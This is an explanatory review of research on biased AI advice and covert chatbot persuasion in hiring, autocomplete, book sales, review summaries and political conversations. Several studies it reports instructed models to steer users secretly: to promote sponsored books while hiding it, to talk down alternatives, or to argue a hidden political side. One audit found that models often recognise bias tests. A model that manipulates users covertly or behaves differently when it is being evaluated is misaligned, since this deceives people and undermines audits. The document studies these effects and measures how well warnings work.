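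Gaudeul and colleagues gave some professionals advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. They told the second group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They report that both groups followed the advice equally often, in 55% of cases.

Choosing between two applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so 55% agreement suggests much less deference than Wilson and colleagues found. One likely reason is that these applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals grounds to disagree with the advice. Even so, human oversight did not prevent discrimination when the model was biased. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, since German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals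 tended to prefer Italian ones. The models were random forests, which are much simpler than language models, and they displayed a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. A chatbot that produces fluent arguments for a candidate might be more persuasive.

Evidence from actual recruiting is somewhat more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database, AI matching, and a combination of the two on a recruitment platform. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI did alone, and lists were fairer when people deliberated more. Four minutes for five résumés leaves little time to deliberate. The study compared ordinary use, however, so the recruiters who deliberated more may have differed in other ways.

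### What audits find in the models

How much this matters depends on how biased the advice actually is. The rates in the experiment came from a method that Wilson and Caliskan used in 2024. In that earlier work, according to the University of Washington, three embedding models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. Recent audits of models that write answers have found much smaller racial gaps, often in the other direction.

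Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call job applicants, showing them one application at a time. The applications came in pairs that differed only in the name, and each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose to call applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found when they sent fictitious applications to large American companies. All 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

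Models may appear unbiased in an audit because they recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When candidates had identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all as tied. When asked the purpose of the request, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They then disguised the audit by giving the candidates different qualifications, balanced across races over many prompts. The models volunteered that the request was a test of fairness or bias only 2% of the time, yet still showed no detectable racial preference. None of the study's 36 comparisons of demographic groups, across hiring, lending and medical triage, was significant after correction for the number of tests.

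The hiring result is the most certain, because extra data ruled out anything larger than a very small penalty for Black-sounding names in the rankings. For lending and triage, the rankings could not rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study reported.

A model can treat individuals erratically even when the average difference between groups is zero. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on Indian surnames and found no significant overall difference between disadvantaged castes and others. But one model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some favoured the disadvantaged group, so the cases are poor evidence of caste bias, though the gap would still matter to the applicant who got 55.

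### Direction and format

Gender bias is easier to find in these models, and it often favours women, contrary to the usual stereotype. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose a candidate, then repeated the test with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women overall. When the models rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model's difference was significant.

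A forced choice can reveal a preference too small to change a rating, as it did in Bai and colleagues' tests. It also reveals preferences based on the order in which candidates are listed. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, a stronger bias than their preference for women. In Roy and colleagues' study, the order effect favored the second résumé, and two of the models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

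The direction of gender bias isn't universal either. Techstrong.ai reports in *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men?* that researchers gave six mid-sized open models job adverts from an Indian government portal and asked them to choose between equally qualified men and women. The models chose women for callbacks less often, especially for better-paid jobs. The bias can also depend on whether the choice helps or harms the person chosen. In a second study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado found that 20 models chose women 56.4% of the time for benefits such as promotions and loans, but chose men and women about equally for harms such as layoffs and evictions.

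A metric that recorded only the size of a bias would not show which group it favours. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12, so their unsigned scores would be nearly the same. An employer who switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-V3.1 would disadvantage men instead of women.

The test's format has to match the employer's tool for the same reason. If recruiters followed every pairwise recommendation from Rozado's models, men would get jobs 76% as often as women, which is below the four-fifths threshold. If they interviewed everyone whose CV scored above a fixed mark, the same models would probably produce a much smaller gap. Wilson and colleagues' results offer little support for the first prediction, because the moderately biased advice they tested was much more lopsided than Rozado's, at about 75 to 25 on average.

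## Writing and shopping assistants that favour one option unannounced

The hiring reviewers knew that they were getting a recommendation. People often use a language model for something else, such as finishing a sentence, finding a book or shortening a product review, and then have less reason to look for a slant. In most experiments on this, researchers instructed the model to favour one option, so the experiments test whether a slanted assistant affects users but not whether ordinary assistants slant the same way. Only one study, of product reviews, measured both the models' default behaviour and its effect on readers.

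### Autocomplete with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. About half of these people got suggestions in favour of social media, and the others got suggestions against it.

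The researchers had to give GPT-3 two hidden instructions to get this slant. The first came before each participant's text and told the model which side to argue. But when someone argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3 continued that person's argument instead, so the researchers added the second just before the latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side. Without them, any lean GPT-3 had on this topic was probably much weaker.

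People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model.

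The assistants also affected the opinions people reported. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other direction, so simply having an assistant can't explain both shifts. The opinions expressed in people's posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as far as the opinions they reported. The survey came shortly after the task, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

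Many of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about several social issues. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) report in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* that participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the effect was consistent across topics and political leanings, and the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

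That comparison may help explain why autocomplete changes people's views. If people were just learning new arguments, reading them in finished form should have had about the same effect. Jakesch and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that people partly infer what they think from what they find themselves writing. In their experiment, posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument would probably have been gradual.

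### A chatbot with books to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot can steer what people choose to buy. They asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, which they expected to receive afterwards. Some used a search engine and others a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the products as sponsored, at random, and promoted them in different ways:

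| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

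Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference to how often people picked one if the chatbot did no more than show sponsored books first. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people. The five models did not differ significantly.

The models praised sponsored books almost every time, but talking down the alternatives better predicted success. They did this by adding caveats to the other books or describing them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and still 29 words longer when the model had instructions to hide what it was doing.

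These differences in wording are a kind of bias metric, and they tracked how much people's choices shifted. Hiding the persuasion cut the share who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points. After Salvi and colleagues accounted for the persuasive techniques and linguistic features of the descriptions, only 1.7 points of that gap remained. A developer might be able to estimate how strongly a chatbot steers people by comparing how it describes rival products. But this is only a correlation. The models adapted to each customer, so customers who were easy to persuade may have drawn out more persuasion. The correlation also comes from models that were instructed to sell.

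Without those instructions, the models described sponsored and other books in much the same way, so showing a book first didn't lead them to promote it. But we can't tell from the experiment whether models favour some books without being told to. If a model always favoured famous authors, for example, sponsored and unsponsored books would benefit equally, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random.

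The choice also mattered little to most participants. When offered a dollar in place of their book, more than 60% in every condition took it, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion produced real conviction, because people kept sponsored books about as readily as other participants kept theirs. But it could also mean that most people didn't much mind which book they got. In the chat conditions, the sponsored book was picked at random from the five that best matched a request, so it was usually about as suitable as the rest. As in the hiring experiment, people followed a bias when the options were similar, which is weak evidence that they would follow it to a clearly worse option.

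### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most people missed the slant in both kinds of experiment. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable, only 10% of those who shared the view the assistant favoured said no, compared with 30% of those who opposed it. However, the researchers asked about participants' original views only after the task, and by then the assistant had slightly shifted their answers. It may therefore have persuaded some of the participants who appeared to have agreed with it all along.

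In the book experiment, each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade openly, 22.3% of people reported a bias, and they were right about 80% of the books they named. When it hid its intent, 14.6% reported one. Judging from the scores, roughly one person in ten also reported a bias when the sponsored books were merely placed first, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. People were therefore only slightly more likely to report a bias when the chatbot hid its persuasion than when it merely placed sponsored books first, but they chose sponsored books much more often.

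Warnings had little effect in either setting. Adding "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the sampling error, the true reduction could be as much as 12 points, but even then the persuasive chatbot would lead far more people to choose sponsored books than simple placement does. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

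The detection score for the labelled version was surprisingly low at 35.1%, given that the screen showed which books were sponsored. Many people may have seen the labels without thinking of open promotion as bias. Telling participants afterwards which books a persuasive chatbot had promoted had a modest effect. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up.

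In the later writing experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias before or after the task didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This surprised Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, because similar warnings can protect people from misinformation. One possible reason is that a slanted suggestion may contain no false claim for people to reject.

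### Summaries that change the tone of a review

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, studied what models do without an instruction to take a side. They had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the score was:

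framing-change rate = summaries whose label differs from the original's / all summaries

The average over reviews and interviews was 26.42%. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* gives almost the same figure for reviews, but the average for reviews alone was about 22%. Individual models ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft.

Labelling errors probably account for some of these changes. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent mistakes on 8% of texts, the labels of a review and a faithful summary would differ about 15% of the time (1 − 0.92²), as often as they did for the best models. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since an ambiguous review tends to have an ambiguous summary, so labelling errors should produce fewer false changes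 than this.

In one of the study's examples, a reviewer liked a tablet's apps, complained about its storage, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5's summary covers all of this in fewer words. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the study counts this as a change of framing, although "negative" seems a fair label for both.

The score also ignores direction. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that the models tended to lean positive. But the first version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for four of the models, and the most common one was from positive to neutral. As a share of all review summaries, the changes were:

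| Model | Neutral or negative to positive | Negative to neutral | Positive to neutral | Neutral or positive to negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.0% | 3.9% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9% | 3.7% | 6.2% | 1.1% | 14.9% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8% | 6.9% | 21.2% | 2.6% | 34.5% |

The first three models made reviews less favourable about as often as they made them more favourable. Phi-3 made reviews less favourable more than twice as often as it made them more favourable. All four are old or small by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to the models that shops use now.

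### From changed summaries to changed purchases

A peer reviewer objected that the researchers had only assumed that these changes affect people, so they added an experiment. They showed 70 people either original reviews or summaries of those reviews. People chose the product about 84% of the time after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, though the published abstract describes it as "32% more likely".

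This gap was measured only on summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, as Alessa and colleagues explain in their reply to the reviewers. The university adds that they picked extreme cases. The models produced these summaries by default, but the researchers chose which ones people saw. Summaries with this kind of change made up about 4% of the review summaries in the table. If each raised purchases by 32 points and no other summary had any effect, the average effect across all summaries would be 0.04 × 32, or about 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying 32 by the headline rate of 26.42% would give 8.5 points, but most of the changes counted in that rate are of kinds the experiment didn't test.

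Those other changes might well cancel the effect. If buyers are put off when a summary makes a positive review neutral, the average effect on sales could be zero or negative. Shoppers could still lose out, because it is harder to tell good products from bad ones when summaries make both positive and negative reviews more neutral.

The framing-change rate is therefore a poor guide to the one effect the researchers tested. Phi-3's rate is more than twice Llama 3 8B's, but the two models turned almost the same share of reviews positive. If those positive changes are what persuades people to buy, the two models should mislead people into buying about equally often. A metric that counted only changes to positive would match the tested effect more closely, but nobody has checked this by comparing readers of different models' summaries.

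The experiment may also exaggerate how much a positive summary matters. According to ScienceBlog, participants chose between two manufacturers of each product. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap, as it did with job applicants. The same people were willing to pay only 4.5% more for a product with a positively reframed summary. Some of the effect could also come from reading something shorter, because the comparison was with full reviews. Including a group that read faithful summaries would have separated the effect of tone from the effect of length.

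Shops and travel sites usually summarise many reviews at once, which could make any bias more consistent. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels with 96,630 customer reviews, using a program that scores the tone of a text from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where a misleading summary could do the most damage.

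This evidence comes from a real product that nobody had slanted for an experiment, but the scoring may account for much of the gap. The scoring program, VADER, gives a score near 1 to any text with much more praise than complaint. Suppose nine guests write reviews that score 0.95 and one writes a review that scores −0.9. The average is about 0.77, but a fair summary with mostly praise and one complaint could still score above 0.9. This effect would also make the gap smaller for hotels that nearly everyone loves, which is what Quan and Shen found. They didn't test readers, so their study can't show whether the summaries lead anyone to book a worse hotel.

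## Political conversations with chatbots that lean

A chatbot that slants its answers about politics could affect how people vote. Developers now publish their own scores for political bias, and several research teams have tested what happens when people discuss politics with models that have no instructions to take a side.

People rarely ask a chatbot how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, but only about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. On Election Day, about 10% of conversations touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, where most voters probably know little and so have less to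 weigh against a slanted answer.

### How developers measure a lean

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides. One might ask for a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for a case for the Republicans'. A second model then grades whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other does badly. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the scores for even-handedness were:

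| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so Anthropic repeated part of it with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude about 92% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

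The score also doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that fails 5% of pairs scores 95% whether it favours the left in all of those pairs or the left in half and the right in half.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Bias was low on neutral questions and higher on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones.

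OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, though. If politics made up 5.75% of ChatGPT's use, as it did of Claude's, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That rate is still low, but it depends on what the grader counts as bias, and the evaluation excludes answers that rely on web search.

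Neither company reports how its models affect users, even in its follow-ups. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers back to the 2025 evaluation without giving a new score. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic reported 99% for its latest models in October. These models all score between 95% and 99%, so the scores can hardly predict which one will influence its users most.

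### Other tests give other answers

A model can help both sides equally when asked and still lean when the user doesn't specify a side. In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to the models behind several chatbots (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. According to AInauten's summary of the test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more than 90% of the time. But the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. These figures therefore probably exaggerate how one-sided the models' normal answers are.

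Forcing a choice produces even more extreme results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a study that asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers used its developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The forced choice may also have magnified slight preferences, as it did with job applicants, and very few people ask a chatbot to choose a candidate.

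Models seem to lean less in ordinary writing tasks. Researchers in Sweden had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and compared the texts with the positions of the parties in parliament. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no party and usually ended up near the centre of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender.

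A model's lean also depends on how a question is worded and what the model is told about the user. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) asked ten models the same questions in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards that user's side.

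Any single score for political lean can miss bias that changes with the user. If a model agrees with both liberals and conservatives when they ask, its average lean could be zero even though every user hears their own views repeated. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that this could reinforce existing divisions, but they didn't test it on users.

### Models told to take a side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot with a strong political lean changes what people think. They recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions produced the lean. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, the conservative one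 on 6%, and the liberal one on none.

In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after discussing each with the chatbot. Liberals usually support one of the topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a conservation law. Conservatives usually support the other, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was.

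The conservative model had the clearest effect. On the liberal topics, it roughly quadrupled the odds of a given shift in the conservative direction compared with the neutral model, among both Democrats and Republicans. On the conservative topics, the liberal model moved members of both parties to the left, while the conservative model moved Democrats to the right but had no significant effect on Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

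The liberal and neutral models both raised support for the liberal topics, and the liberal model raised it no more than the neutral one did. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the neutral model's effect left the liberal model little room to add anything. The neutral model may have had a slight lean of its own, or people may be more likely to support a conservation law once someone explains it. The experiment can't tell whether the neutral model's effect came from bias or from people learning about the topics.

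In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They submitted a first budget, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final one. The largest changes came when the model opposed the participant's party. In percentage points of the budget, they were:

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
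| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

From the first budget to the last, each group moved about 8 points of its budget towards the other party's priorities. Four of the eight changes were statistically significant compared with those of people who used the neutral model.

People's reliance on the model helps explain the size of the shifts. In the budget task, 48% asked for its opinion, compared with about 6% in the task on obscure topics. Participants were also only playing the role of mayor, so their decisions affected no constituents and they lost nothing by following bad advice.

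Recognising the bias didn't seem to help. Of the people given a slanted model, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the rest. But someone who suspects every chatbot would also count as having spotted the slant, and people may have noticed it only because the model argued for a large change in their views. This group also had only about 100 people, too few to detect a modest benefit.

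The finding on knowledge of AI is weaker than the abstract makes it sound. Fisher and colleagues report that people who said they knew more about AI than average were somewhat less affected, and they recommend education as a remedy. But the result was significant at the usual threshold only for Democrats on conservative topics. The paper also describes adding AI knowledge to the analysis as a control variable, which can show whether knowledgeable people's opinions moved differently overall, but not whether a slanted model moved them less. Testing that would require comparing the effect of the slant in people with more and less knowledge. Fisher and colleagues do call the result a hypothesis for further research.

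### Models that nobody told to take a side

The best-known early test of a default lean is *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Potter, Lai and colleagues. They asked 18 models to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and all 18 picked Biden. They then had 935 registered American voters discuss the candidates for five exchanges with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, none of which had instructions to persuade anyone. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 percentage points before the conversation to 4.6 afterwards.

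In a group of 935 people, a 3.9-point shift in the lead is about 36 votes. Each person who switches from Trump to Biden changes the lead by two votes, so 18 switches would be enough. That is a small number of people in a survey, but the same shift would decide a close election if it happened among all voters and lasted until they voted.

The figure is hard to attribute to the models' lean because it compares the same voters before and after their conversations, and all three chatbots preferred the same candidate, leaving none with a different lean for comparison. Some voters might have moved towards Biden after reading a neutral summary of both candidates' policies. The models and candidates are also out of date, so the study is now mostly useful as the first sign that an ordinary chatbot might move votes.

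Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models' overall preference for one party looked small because their extreme positions on different issues cancelled out. The conclusion is also the paper's title, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive even in informational contexts*.

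If a model's left and right leans on different issues cancel out, a test that reports only the average would show the model as neutral, even if a user who asks about drug policy gets answers that lean strongly left. People ask about one issue at a time, so a useful metric has to report the lean on each issue separately.

Aldahoul and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which voters discussed political issues with a chatbot to get information. These voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the same preference as the chatbot. Following the news and being interested in politics made no detectable difference. Neither did familiarity with language models, which is another reason to doubt that knowing about AI protects people.

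Five points is the largest effect they report, so the typical effect is smaller. It is still considerable for a conversation in which the person wanted information and the model had no goal of persuading them. The experiment links a default lean to changed opinions more directly than the others do, but it doesn't show whether the changed opinions were worse.

### Why influence is not the same as harm

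So far, the experiments treat any change in opinion as a sign of bias. But people ask chatbots questions to learn, and someone who learns something may reasonably change their mind.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied Americans who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. They told GPT-4.1 to persuade these people of the economists' view without making anything up. After three exchanges, agreement with the mistaken belief had fallen by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 84% of a standard deviation. This is about four times the shift that Jakesch and colleagues' slanted writing assistant produced in reported opinions, but most people would call it an improvement if the economists are right.

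The size of a chatbot's influence can't show whether that influence is harmful. To judge that, researchers need some idea of what people would have concluded after hearing the arguments presented fairly. Influence is harmful to the extent that it leads people away from that conclusion, and helpful if it brings them closer.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes measuring this with deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together to hold moderated discussions and question experts, and then survey them again. The change between the two surveys estimates how opinion would move if people had the time and information to think an issue through.

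The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and compared the changes in opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls. The conversations changed people's views substantially. Proposals that gained support after them also tended to have gained support in the deliberative polls. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' influence is broadly good.

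Their reasoning is sensible, and it improves on treating every changed opinion as damage. If a chatbot pushed its own agenda, we would have no particular reason to expect its effects to match those of a process designed to be balanced. The most natural explanation for a match is that both gave people relevant facts and arguments.

But the correlation could be positive even if the models were biased. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by +6, 0 and −6 points, and conversations with a chatbot change it by +13, +7 and +1. The correlation is 1, yet support for every proposal ends up 7 points higher after the chatbot conversations than after deliberation. If all three proposals came from the same party, that would be a large partisan bias, and the benchmark's main result wouldn't reveal it.

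A model's political lean could even create the correlation. If the proposals that gained most in the deliberative polls were mostly ones the left prefers, a model that pushed people to the left would match the polls fairly well without informing anyone. To rule this out, researchers could compare the changes separately for the proposals each party supports, and check whether the models moved people further than deliberation did.

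A positive correlation also doesn't rule out harm on particular issues. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, deliberation would account for only 25% of the variation in the chatbots' effects. Much of the rest would be noise, but some could be slant. A model might help users on 60 proposals and mislead them on five, and those five might include the one that decides an election.

People also reach their conclusions differently in a deliberative poll, where they hear from fellow citizens who disagree with them and know that the organisers tried to balance the materials. Someone talking to a chatbot has one source and can't easily tell what it left out. People who learn to trust that source because it was right about 65 proposals will be more vulnerable if a later version is slanted. Some people would object to being steered without their knowledge even if the conclusion was correct.

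*DeliberationBench* is therefore moderate evidence that today's models are not mostly misleading people about policy, but weak evidence that they have no harmful lean. The best evidence of a harmful lean would come from randomly assigning people to models that lean in different directions, then comparing each group's views with the results of a deliberative poll on the same issue. If one group ended up well to the left of the poll results and the other well to the right, information alone could not explain the difference.

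### Telling people about the bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison mainly tested whether people resist a chatbot they believe is biased. Before the conversation, they warned some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, telling Democrats that it leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left. A stronger version of the warning added facts about the donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him beside a politician from the opposing party.

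| What people saw first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| Warning of bias against their party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger warning of bias against their party | 0.86 | 28% |

A more general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to correct them had no detectable effect. A warning apparently works only if people believe that the bias is against them.

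The true reduction may be larger than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people for agreeing with a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again, even without a conversation. If 0.3 of the 1.20 points came from this, the conversation accounted for 0.9, and the stronger warning removed 0.34 of that, or 38%.

Judging from the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning stayed engaged, and they wrote more and argued more. But the information they argued against was accurate, or at least matched the consensus of economists, so the warning kept them from accepting a correction. Democrats and Republicans resisted the same model for opposite reasons, since one group believed it leaned right and the other believed it leaned left. This kind of distrust depends on what people have heard about a chatbot and may have nothing to do with how biased it is.

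Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a specific, true warning. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot secretly instructed to persuade them. Some saw no label, some saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and some saw that label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

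Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, which is effectively the same. It rose by only 6.3 points when people were shown the instructions. The AI label probably failed because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI. The EU's AI Act has required this kind of label for chatbots since August 2026.

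Showing people the instructions helped much more than the "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, or the warnings about slanted autocomplete, which had no detectable effect. This may be because people could read exactly what the chatbot would argue for and how, but the tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. Even when people saw the instructions, about half of the chatbot's effect remained. The experiment required at least two exchanges, whereas in real life some people would see the instructions and leave.

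Publishing a model's secret instructions helps only if the lean was instructed, because a model that leans by default has no such instructions. For a default lean, a developer would have to tell users which way the model leans on the issue they are asking about, but the results of current tests conflict too much to support such a warning. A vaguer warning would probably have no effect, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning had none. A warning that named the wrong side could make people reject good information.

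## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

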